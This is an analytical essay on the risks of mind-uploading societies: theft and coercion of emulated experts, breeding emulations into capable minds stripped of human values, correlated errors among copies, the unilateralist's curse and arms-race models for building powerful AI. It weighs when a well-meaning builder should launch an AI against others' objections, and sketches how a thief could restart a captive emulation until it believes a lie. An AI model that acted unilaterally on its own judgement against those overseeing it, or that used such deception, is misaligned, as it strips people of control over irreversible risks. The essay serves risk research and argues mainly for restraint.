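### Stolen computing and stolen minds

A builder who can't afford hardware might steal processor time instead. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether computer security favours attackers or defenders. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time were easy to steal. An unsafe build might need only a small share of the whole society's processor time. One millionth of what a billion emulations use would be enough to run a thousand of them. If they were emulated at the lowest level of detail, the hardware for those thousand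 could do the Grok 4 run in about six days.

Stealing an emulation would be worse, because the thief would get the skill as well. Suppose only a thousand emulations know how to build a powerful AI, and all of them are careful. A thief without that knowledge could copy one and tell it that it was working on an approved project. If it became suspicious, the thief could restart it from the same saved state and try a different story. Salamon recommends repeated testing to careful projects, but a thief could use it equally well to find a lie that the emulation believes. The number of potential builders would then depend on how many people could steal an expert and run it, however careful the experts were.

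The thief would still have to rely on a captive expert they couldn't supervise. An expert who guessed the truth could make subtle mistakes that the thief wouldn't recognise, and every restart would give the expert another chance to guess. Those mistakes might ruin the project or produce an AI even less safe than the thief intended.

*The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, compares a digital mind to money in a bank because both are computer records that thieves might reach. The writer would want his own copy to have strong encryption, a remote location-finder and a way to erase itself if stolen. Encryption would protect a stored copy, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt a mind to run it, and an intruder could take it then. The location-finder would be useless on a computer with no network connection, and a competent thief would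 remove the self-erase function before starting the copy.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with free software, because they see some reason to think the computers running emulations can be kept secure. They think openness may be more dangerous if deep insecurity proves unavoidable. Theft of an emulated expert is a good example of that danger, since with free emulation software a thief would need only the expert's file and some hardware.

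### Breeding something that is no longer human

A builder could also reach an unsafe AI by selectively breeding emulations, without understanding how the brain works. The builder would make many copies from one saved state, change each slightly at random, give them all the same tests and use the best performers as the parents of the next generation. Salamon points out that the variations could be in education as well as biology, so a cautious builder might vary only what each copy learned.

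The danger is that a programming test doesn't measure whether a copy would still object to hurting people. A change that weakened guilt or affection might even raise the copy's score by reducing distractions. After many generations, the result could be a very able mind with few human values. It would then be like a designed AI except that it began as a copy of a person, and its makers might trust it for too long because it still talked like that person.

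*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a 2019 workshop where the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn worried about highly capable emulations that "aren't quite human". He suggested that if an emulation could become more capable by giving up part of its humanity, emulations alone could set off a runaway increase in ability. Salamon sees a similar danger in ordinary competition, because employers who could engineer job skills separately from the rest of a mind would have little reason to pay for the rest. Randal Koene, who founded the organisation behind the workshop, raised the possibility that a single uploaded bad actor could become all-powerful.

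Breeding would take a lot of computing, at least for a lone emulation. Suppose each generation has a thousand variants, and each needs a week of experienced time to show what it can do. At 10^18 operations a second, one generation would take about 6×10^26 operations, slightly more than the Grok 4 training run. Fifty generations would take sixty times as much as that run, and more detailed emulations would take thousands of times more again. But a rich clan with enough hardware to run a thousand variants at a thousand times human speed could finish all fifty generations in under nine hours. At the workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and thought engineered systems would do better.

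Because the tests are slow, the other emulations would have a chance to intervene. A week-long test would last a week for anyone running at the same speed as the variants, however fast the hardware, so fifty generations would give them nearly a year to notice that the winners were changing. But the people most likely to try breeding might be poor at noticing. Most random changes to a brain do damage, so they would already have ignored one good reason to stop, which is that breeding would create thousands of broken copies of a person, perhaps of themselves.

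## Do a billion copies make a billion independent decisions?

A billion copies would probably not make a billion independent decisions. Two copies recently started from the same file have the same memories, training and habits of thought. If their original would have overlooked a flaw in an AI design, both copies will probably overlook it too, so the second copy's opinion adds little to the first's.

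A billion emulations might also descend from very few people. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would be copies descended from "a few hundred humans", the ones most productive in that world. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, puts the number at a few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand, which fits Hanson's estimate that a thousand clans would earn most of the wages. The figure comes from economic reasoning about competition, and Hanson considers variations in which many more clans succeed or laws restrict copying. A thousand clans of a million copies each is still a reasonable case to work through.

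### A clan part and a personal part

In the model of honest mistakes, a judge builds when their error is large enough to make a harmful act look good. To allow for copying, we can split each error into a clan part, which all members of a clan share, and a personal part, which belongs to one copy. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two members of the same clan, the error of copy j in clan i is

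√ρ × C(i) + √(1 − ρ) × P(i, j)

C and P are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. So every copy's total error still has a standard deviation of one, whatever the value of ρ.

With many independent judges, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead falls to one half when the act is bad enough that the average number of mistaken judges is 0.69. The chance that no judge is mistaken is then exp(−0.69), or about 0.5.

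If ρ is 1, each clan is a single judge, so there are a thousand judges. Each must have a 0.069% chance of being wrong, which happens when the act's value is 3.2 standard deviations below zero. If ρ is 0, there are a billion judges. Each must then have only a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of being wrong, which requires the act's value to be 6.1 standard deviations below zero.

If ρ is 0.9, the clan part has a weight of 0.949 and the personal part a weight of 0.316. The most optimistic of a thousand clans typically has a clan part of 3.2, which contributes 3.03. The most optimistic of a million copies typically has a personal part of 4.83, which contributes 1.53. These add up to 4.56, and the full calculation, which allows for other combinations, gives just under 4.6. At that distance about 2.3 independent judges in a million would be wrong. The effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent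 judges that would produce the same risk, is therefore 0.69 divided by 2.3 millionths, or roughly 300,000.

| Correlation within a clan (ρ) | Act's value at which a mistaken build has an even chance | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | −3.7 | 5,700 |
| 0.9 | −4.6 | 300,000 |
| 0.5 | −5.8 | 190 million |
| 0 | −6.1 | 1 billion |

A clan of copies counts as one judge only if its members are almost exactly alike. Even a small error that members don't share matters, because a million copies will nearly always include one whose individual error is close to five standard deviations. Lowering the correlation between members' errors (ρ) from 1 to 0.99 multiplies the effective number of independent judges by almost six, and at 0.5 most of the protection that comes from their similarity is gone.

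The risk remains serious even if all copies of the same mind make the same decision. If one informed judge in a thousand would wrongly approve an unsafe build, a thousand clans of such copies still have a 63% chance of including at least one that approves it.

Correlation helps much more if very large errors are common. With the power-law errors considered earlier, a thousand uniform clans produce one mistaken clan on average when an act's value is about 6 standard deviations below zero. A billion independent judges still produce one mistaken judge on average when the value is about 600 standard deviations below zero.

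### Correlation does more harm to a vote

Statisticians have another formula for the effective number of judges, due to Leslie Kish. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it gives

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kish's formula measures how much information the judges' pooled opinions contain. With r at 0.9, a clan of a million is worth 1.1 independent judges, so a thousand independent clans are worth about 1,100. The same billion emulations would be as informative as 1,100 independent judges if they voted, but as dangerous as 300,000 if any of them could act alone. The two figures differ because averaging cancels the personal errors and leaves the clan errors, while the most optimistic copy has large errors of both kinds.

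AI models show the same pattern, although they are only an analogy for emulated people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026), nine language models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that a hundred people had labelled. By Kish's formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. But at least one model was wrong on 71% of the items. With the error rates Kohli reports, nine independent models would have made at least one mistake on about 97% of items, and about three would have done so on 71%. So the panel was equivalent to slightly more independent judges in its chance of making at least one error than in the information it provided.

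*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, a dissenter usually had the right answer. In a society where any one builder can act, the dissenter may be the builder who thinks a dangerous design is safe, and strong correlation doesn't reliably rule out such a dissenter either.

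For anyone who can influence which people become originals, the value of variety depends on how builds are approved. A wide variety of originals makes a vote more accurate, but if anyone can build alone, it also makes it more likely that somebody will be badly wrong.

### How alike would copies be?

Nobody can measure ρ for emulations, because none exist. Identical twins are the nearest human comparison, since they share genes but have separate memories. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of human clones, supposes that genes account for roughly half of the variation in psychological traits and a shared upbringing for perhaps another fifth. On those figures, twins raised together would correlate at about 0.7. Fresh copies would also share the experiences that twins don't, so their correlation should start very close to 1.

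According to the notes, clones would probably be alike in intelligence and personality but disagree considerably about politics and ideology. They might also disagree about whether a powerful AI is safe. That judgment may be more like forming a political opinion than taking an intelligence test, because the evidence is thin and people fall back on whom they trust. The 0.7 is also a rough figure for traits in general, and the figure for attitudes to risk could be quite different.

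*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the closest AI experiment to copies of one mind. It covered 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap.

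ρ measures the correlation between underlying errors, which differs from the correlation between passes and failures. If each agent failed half the time, a correlation of 0.92 between failures would correspond to a ρ of about 0.99. That would put copies near the top of the table. But some of the shared failures may have carried over from one agent to the other with the work, which would make the copies look more alike than they were.

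Related models that aren't copies are much less alike. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 0.92 figure comes from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not get rid of shared errors.

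Those results also cast doubt on the assumption that clans err independently. The people they were copied from would probably have gone to similar universities and read the same papers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. If we add an error component that all clans share, so that errors have a correlation of 0.2 between clans and 0.9 within them, the chance of a mistaken build is 50% at about −4.25, and the effective number of judges falls from 300,000 to about 65,000.

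Spiro found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older AI models on 568 forecasting questions. It is that high partly because he measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. On that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistaken belief.

The most capable clans might make the most similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more correlated with each other, even when they were wrong. If the same held for people, the few hundred best researchers would count as fewer independent judges than a few hundred people chosen at random, because they would all have learned the same methods. Extending the finding to people is a guess, because AI developers train their models on much of the same text, while people's lives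 vary more.

### What would pull copies apart

Copies begin to diverge as soon as they start running. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book describes two groups of Elon Musks in a bar, one branched off in 2105 and the other in 2120. The earlier branch remembers the original's human life but has missed much of the emulated life that shaped the later branch's views. At high speeds, copies would diverge quickly. At a thousand times human speed, two copies that separated a month ago would each have lived about 82 years since then.

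Different jobs probably make copies diverge more than time alone does. Someone who has spent decades investigating AI accidents will look for different faults from someone who has spent them selling AI products, even if they share a childhood. Copies in different jobs also see different secret information. And builders usually judge their own designs, so copies with separate projects wouldn't all be judging the same thing. They might all tend to trust a certain kind of safety test, but the test could mislead one of them and not another.

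The effect of age is less obvious. Hanson expects emulations to become more conscientious, more trusting and less inclined to crime with age, and to prefer peace to excitement. He also expects their minds to become inflexible, leaving them unable to compete with younger workers within a few subjective centuries. An old copy might therefore be less willing to gamble than a young copy of the same person, but slower to accept that a familiar method had become dangerous.

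Deliberately altering copies could make members of a clan differ faster than experience would. If engineers used Hanson's thousand tweaks to make a thousand versions of each of the thousand clans, and every version judged AI designs independently, there would be a million judges. The value at which a design had an even chance of being built by mistake would then fall from −3.2 to −4.8. Most tweaks wouldn't change judgement that much. But a tweak that reduced anxiety to make people work better could make everyone who had it too optimistic in the same way, even in different clans.

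Other features of Hanson's scenario would keep copies alike. Training one emulation and copying it many times is cheaper than training each worker separately, so much of a clan would share a professional education as well as a childhood. Most workers would be near the age of peak productivity, and most would be short-lived copies with only a few hours to diverge from the emulation they split from. Clans might offer members constant advice based on what had worked for similar copies, which would spread mistakes as well as good ideas. An employer could make workers even more alike by repeatedly restarting them from one saved state.

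So ρ would vary within a single clan. It might be close to 1 among short-lived copies of one programmer made this morning, but nearer to the value for twins between two branches that separated a subjective century ago. A clan with a hundred branches that had become independent would count as a hundred judges, even if everyone within each branch agreed perfectly. Hanson lists the breakup of clans among his variations, and for this question such a breakup would matter more than the number of copies.

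### When a whole clan is wrong

Correlation changes how mistaken copies cluster, but not their average number. When an unsafe build is five standard deviations below zero, about 290 of a billion copies will wrongly approve it on average, whatever the correlation ρ. If errors are independent, the mistaken copies are scattered individuals, and there will almost certainly be at least one. If ρ is 0.9, the chance that any copy is wrong falls to 13%, but when any are, about 2,200 are wrong on average. If ρ is 1, the chance is only 0.03%, but then at least a million copies are wrong together.

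This bunching makes an unsafe build much less likely if one mistaken copy is enough to carry it out. It helps less when attempts usually fail, because a mistaken clan can make many attempts. Suppose each mistaken copy makes one attempt, with a one in a thousand chance of success. Perfectly correlated errors then lead to an unsafe AI 0.03% of the time, compared with 25% for independent errors. But if the chance of success is one in a million, perfect correlation only reduces the risk from 0.03% to 0.02%.

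A large clan can afford research that a lone emulation can't, which makes the comparison worse. One mistaken clan could pool its savings and go ahead, whereas 290 scattered enthusiasts might be harmless. The need for partners protects against a lone mistaken judge, but not against a clan whose members already agree.

Clan members who make the same mistake are unlikely to warn each other about it. In Kohli's experiment, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. A careful builder who asked a thousand copies of herself to check a design could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

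If ρ is 0.9, most of the clan would still disagree with its most optimistic member, but only mildly. In the example where the act's true value is −4.6, a clan that produces a mistaken builder typically also has a large shared error, so its average member would estimate the value at about −1.3. Most members would think building was a bad idea but underestimate how bad, so they might not try very hard to stop it.

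### Who gets scanned first

With only a few hundred or a thousand originals, the choice of each one matters a great deal. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers. Someone who gives up a successful life for an uncertain procedure may be unusually tolerant of risk, and every copy would inherit that tolerance. For an act at −4.2, a thousand perfectly uniform clans have about a 1.3% chance of a mistaken build. If all the originals were one standard deviation more optimistic than average, the chance would be 50%.

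Volunteers might have other reasons, though. A dying person gives up much less by being scanned, so volunteering would be little evidence of their general attitude to risk. Some people who hope to become emulations also worry a lot about unsafe AI. Hanson expects later scans to be of young people who are better able to learn. If the procedure had become reliable by then, volunteering would be weaker evidence of risk tolerance.

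Competition would then determine which originals have a million copies. Hanson expects successful emulations to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. People who reach the very top have often taken large risks that happened to turn out well, and selecting for productivity doesn't separate good judgement from luck. The most copied minds may therefore be less cautious than their conscientiousness suggests.

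The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that if so few people are copied, employers would choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such people would seldom start a secret AI project, but they would also seldom refuse to work on one. Their employers would therefore make the decisions that mattered, and there could be fewer independent judges than clans.

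Copying from only a few originals also changes the odds that some emulations would be malicious. If one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance, as Bostrom finds plausible, a thousand randomly chosen originals have only a 0.1% chance of including one. Copies start with their original's character, although some might become bitter later. But if one of the thousand were such a person, there would be a million copies of them.

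Careful selection could lower that chance further, since it is far easier to examine a thousand people thoroughly than a billion. Examiners could look at how candidates had handled dangerous work and reject anyone who persistently dismissed warnings. But they would need a very good test to keep out a rare and capable liar, and a candidate's record before the scan wouldn't show how copies might behave after decades of competition. Every employer would also have to use only the approved clans. Otherwise, if those clans turned down profitable but dangerous work, an employer could scan and copy someone less careful.

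## Should a well-meaning emulation act on its own judgement?

Even a society that carefully chose which people to emulate would contain AI builders who mean well and are sometimes wrong. Suppose one of them has designed a powerful AI. She has checked it, thinks it is safe and expects it to protect everyone from the unsafe AIs that others might build. Most of the others who could build it think it is too dangerous, but none of them can stop her.

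Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse gives a well-meaning emulation reason to be much more reluctant to act than her own estimate suggests. Under their "principle of conformity", people in her position should become less likely to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow it. Builders can pool their evidence and try to agree. Each can correct her own estimate for the chance that she is the most optimistic judge. Or she can let a group or an institution decide, even if she still thinks the decision is wrong.

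### How high to set the bar

Sensible bidders at an auction allow for the winner's curse by offering less than they think an item is worth. A builder can make a similar allowance by acting only if her estimate is above some threshold. To find the best threshold, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible acts follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each agent's estimate has an independent error of the same typical size. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

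The threshold rises because the group acts on its highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates usually contains a larger error. At the best threshold, an act that only just qualifies has an average value of zero, once we allow for that error. Extending the calculation gives thresholds of about 3.2 for a thousand agents and 6.1 for a billion.

On these assumptions, if a billion agents all used the corrected threshold of 6.1, the chance that any of them carried out an act with a true value of −1 would be about 0.06% instead of a near certainty, and at least one would still almost certainly carry out an act worth +1. Self-restraint could therefore in principle remove nearly all the risk from honest mistakes in a large population.

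But almost all the agents would have to get the threshold right. If the billion agents thought there were only a thousand of them and used 3.2, about 13,000 would carry out the harmful act. If just one in a million ignored the rule and followed their own estimate, that would be a thousand agents, and about 160 of them would act. Overestimating the number of agents is the safer mistake, since someone could still build a good AI later but could not undo an unsafe one.

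The correction also depends on normally distributed errors. With the power-law errors considered earlier, the largest error among a billion judges would have a 50% chance of falling between about 540 and 910. A difference of one or two units in the true value would be too small to detect against that much variation, so no threshold could separate good acts from bad ones.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do this calculation in real cases. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would have plenty of time for the mathematics, but she still wouldn't know how many others could build the AI or how wrong they tend to be.

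### What she can learn from everyone else's restraint

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the standard account of the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who follow their own judgement naively. In its example, several scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Good and bad papers are equally common, and each scientist forms a private impression of the paper, with the same chance of being right. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If everyone follows their own impression, that happens only when all the others think the paper is bad.

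Suppose three scientists each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper is good. One who likes the paper should reason that her choice matters only if the other two dislike it, in which case there is only a 25% chance that the paper is good. With fifteen scientists, the chance is less than one in a million.

But she can't simply conclude that she should stay silent. If all the scientists reasoned that way, they would stay silent whatever they thought, and she could learn nothing from their silence. She would then be right to trust her own impression, and the argument would start again. The essay's solution is for each scientist to leave the decision partly to chance. In a group of fifteen, each one who likes the paper should publish it about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions. As the group grows,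 the figure settles at about 42%.

That is still a poor result, but the essay's formulas give better ones when wrongly building an AI is much worse than wrongly holding back. Suppose it is 99 times as bad, so that a builder needs to be 99% sure. If builders' impressions are right only 90% of the time, none should ever build alone. If they are right 99.9% of the time, the chance that a very large group builds an unsafe AI settles at about 0.2%. Because of this restraint, the group would also fail to build a safe AI about 10% of the time.

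Copies of one person fit this kind of reasoning unusually well. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considers agents who have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. Because they are identical, they all arrive at the same strategy. Armstrong proves that if this is the best strategy they could share, no agent can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. A change by one of n agents has the same effect on the expected result as all n making the same change at 1/n of the size, so if no small change by everyone would help, no change by one agent would either.

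A copy who understands this should ask what happens if every copy with evidence like hers builds, rather than what happens if she alone does. But Armstrong also proves that when the best strategy involves chance, one agent can change her own probabilities without making the expected result any worse. A copy who is supposed to build 15% of the time could correctly conclude that building for certain would do no harm, on average, if she were the only one to do it. If a million copies acted on that reasoning, the harm would be very large.

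Armstrong thinks agents could plausibly do better if each had a different role. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting only the tallest person able to act decide. Copies of one person would all be the same height, but they could let the oldest copy decide. Anyone following the rule would still need to know who else could build an AI, and they might not know about a secret project.

The number of rivals also affects how much she can learn from their inaction. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends asking why nobody else has carried out an idea, since others may have seen a problem with it. In a population that doubles every three weeks, half the possible builders would have existed for less than three weeks. Many of them might have done nothing only because they hadn't thought of the idea yet.

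Evidence about how people handle such situations is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment in which jurors took account of when their own vote would matter, and a study of federal auctions in which firms corrected their bids sensibly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* refers to evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law tend to reason in ways that produce the curse. Firms that overbid in auctions lose money and can learn from it, but a builder of unsafe AI wouldn't get a second try.

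### Talking, voting and deferring

Discussion looks especially promising for copies. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues note that real people rarely start with the same assumptions, but two fresh copies of one person very nearly would. But copies also share their mistakes, so an emulation would learn more from other clans, who don't share her assumptions and may be her competitors.

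Explaining the design to outsiders could also give it away. Bostrom and colleagues describe scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV and can't ask anyone else whether to publish without revealing what they know. Emulations could partly avoid this problem. A reviewer from another clan could send a copy to study the design, report only "safe" or "unsafe", and then end. The reviewer's clan would learn nothing it could use, though both sides would have to trust the computer the copy ran on.

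If an emulation can't consult anyone, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she act only if she thinks most of those able to act would approve. They admit that people overestimate how many others share their views, but expect the rule to help if optimists realise they are optimists. A copy could predict her own clan's vote very well, but the rule would require her to predict the vote of all the clans.

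A real vote would be far better. A majority of fifteen judges who are each right 75% of the time is wrong less than 2% of the time, whereas the fifteen scientists who left their choices partly to chance were wrong about 30% of the time. Someone would have to decide who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought using it would be wrong. Leaving them out tilts the result towards acting. With emulations, if every copy has a vote, a clan can also win by making more copies.

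Speed would make voting harder too. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar and agreed on safety guidelines. To emulations running at a thousand times human speed, that pause would seem to last about 600 years. They might be willing to wait for a vote among themselves, but waiting for slower emulations or biological humans to vote would take extraordinary patience.

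An emulation could obey the law, if there is one. This is the easiest rule to follow, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that when countries have different laws, the country most in favour of an act is most likely to allow it. The unilateralist's curse then applies to governments instead of individuals. The emulation could also move to a country that allows the act as quickly as a network could transfer her file.

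### When somebody else might build first

Doing nothing also carries a risk, which the argument so far has left out. In a society with many builders, somebody else may build an unsafe AI while the emulation waits, and her own AI might have prevented that.

Suppose each builder has a yearly chance s of producing a safe AI that prevents all later unsafe builds, and a yearly chance u of producing an unsafe one. A population of N builders produces safe AIs at a rate of Ns a year and unsafe ones at a rate of Nu. The chance that the first is unsafe is

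Nu / (Nu + Ns) = u / (u + s)

If safe builds are three times as likely as unsafe ones, the chance of an unsafe one coming first is 25%, whether there are a million builders or a billion. A larger population only makes the first build come sooner. This is the best argument against worrying about population size, but it depends on both kinds of work speeding up equally as the population grows.

Yudkowsky's reasoning in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) suggests that extra emulated minds would help developers of unsafe AI more than those working on safe AI ("FAI" means friendly AI, or AI with good goals). He was writing about economic growth, but the same reasoning applies to emulations. He expects work on safe AI to depend on a series of mathematical insights, each building on the last, so extra people can't speed it up much. He thinks developers of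 an unsafe AI could more easily divide the work, cobble the pieces together and make up for a lack of understanding with more computing power.

To take an extreme case, suppose a safe AI needs ten years of work that can't be divided among workers, and unsafe builds occur at an average rate of 5% a year. The chance that an unsafe one comes first is 1 − exp(−0.05 × 10), or 39%. With ten times the population, unsafe builds occur at ten times the rate while the safe project still takes ten years, so the chance rises to 99%.

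Even if extra people helped a good deal, they might not help enough. If ten times the population cut the safe project from ten years to five, the chance of an unsafe AI coming first would be 92%. To keep that chance at its original 39%, the safe project would have to finish in one year.

Nobody has shown that safety work is so hard to divide. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that institutions such as peer review already let many people work on problems that seem to need one long chain of thought. A reply to the LessWrong question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites an interview in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim. How much harder safety work is to divide than other AI research may also depend on what makes an AI unsafe. If the main danger is careless testing, thousands of extra testers could be very useful.

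*Economic growth and parallelization of work* raises a different objection that matters more for emulations. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each researcher gets more done in a lifetime, so more of the work happens in sequence within one mind. Speeding up emulations therefore has a different effect from adding more of them. If all builders ran ten times faster, the safe project would take one year and the rate of unsafe builds would be 50% a year, so the chance of an unsafe AI coming first would stay at 39%. If unsafe builds instead depended mainly on hardware and stayed at 5% a year, the chance would fall to about 5%. On this argument, a society that wanted the benefits of emulated researchers would do better to run a few very fast than to run a great many.

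Whether a selfless builder should launch her AI now or wait can depend on how quickly others produce unsafe ones. Suppose her design has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and another year of work would halve that. If others produce unsafe AIs at a rate of 5% a year, waiting gives a total risk of about 14%, so she should wait. At 50% a year, waiting gives a total risk of 45%, so she should launch now. The two options are equally risky at about 12% a year. A larger population could raise the rate enough to make it reasonable to launch an AI that its own designer thinks has a 20% chance of being unsafe.

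But the 20% is her own estimate, and she is the one ready to launch. If thousands of others with similar designs and fears are all still waiting, she has probably underestimated either the danger of her design or the benefit of another year's work. She also helps create the danger she fears, because other builders will include people like her when they estimate how soon an unsafe AI will appear.

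### Why more rivals take less care

A well-meaning builder may also care who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

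A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity needn't involve hatred, because somebody who sincerely believes that her rivals would give their AI worse values also has reason to want to beat them.

In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. The added risk matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. These effects balance when

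s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the expected cost shrinks as n grows, because each team is less likely to win and therefore less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams take no risks at all. The chance of disaster is 50% with four teams, 80% with ten and 99.8% with a thousand.

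More teams can be safer if each knows only its own capability, because the weaker teams then take the greatest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger group. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, but it rises to 64% with twenty. In a society of a thousand rival clans, the race would be safe only if capability mattered enormously.

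Openness can also increase the risk in this model. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. So discussions that help builders correct honest mistakes could make a race more dangerous by revealing who is ahead. Copies of one person would find it hard to hide their abilities from each other even without such discussions.

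*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that sharing could help if teams published their actual discoveries as soon as they made them. All the teams would then have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead by racing. Gan recognises that real publication would be slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals would read it too. In a society of a billion emulations, anyone who wanted to build an unsafe AI on purpose would also read it.

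Gan's model also suggests that one careful team can achieve little. In an invented example, three AI companies that race get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company slows to the common pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so much of the benefit is lost. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that extra time produces useful safety knowledge. With a thousand clans, one clan's restraint would presumably matter even less.

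*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research tries to keep up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and going slowly are both stable, because each company does what it expects the other to do. A well-meaning emulation might therefore do more good by showing others that she is waiting than by waiting in secret.

### Haven't lone dissenters often been right?

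*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, argues that people who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good. It lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was false. People already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to punishment by the authorities, so the essay argues that a principle adding more is unnecessary. It says that some technologies, such as weapons, do call for special caution, but that their dangers are already well known.

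Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it isn't clear that following their principle would have made history go better, and in the 2013 version of their paper they call it embarrassing that, under the principle, Galileo should apparently have obeyed the Church. Their replies include that people may remember the rebels who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. Another is that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse usefully counteracted their conformity. If so, removing the curse could make things worse wherever people are still too obedient.

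The most interesting reply is that humanity may have been lucky. Centuries of inventors and scientists in effect made one large bet, that new knowledge would turn out to be good for us. Thousands of successes don't count as thousands of independent tests if they all depended on that bet. Anyone who accepts this explanation should follow the principle now. Those who think the curse was instead correcting too much conformity should first ask whether emulations would be too conformist, which they might be if employers chose the most obedient workers to copy.

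Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that society usually copes with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if it might have side effects, because that testing is meant to catch them. Markets encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of those ideas fail without doing much damage. For something like cooling the planet with chemicals, he expects governments to negotiate before anyone acts.

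Armstrong thinks the curse still matters for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. His drug example also suggests that an emulation can develop an unpopular theory of AI safety, argue for it and even design the AI, as long as others examine the design before anyone runs it. She needs to follow the principle only when deciding whether to run the AI, because nobody could reverse that step.

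The historical argument for acting alone is much weaker when applied to unsafe AI. Semmelweis could have been wrong about hand-washing without endangering humanity, and Australia survived the introduction of rabbits. Our history also couldn't include a mistake that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. One reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argued that if the machine gun's inventor had held back, someone else would have invented it a little later. That decision mostly affected timing, whereas an unsafe AI could end humanity.

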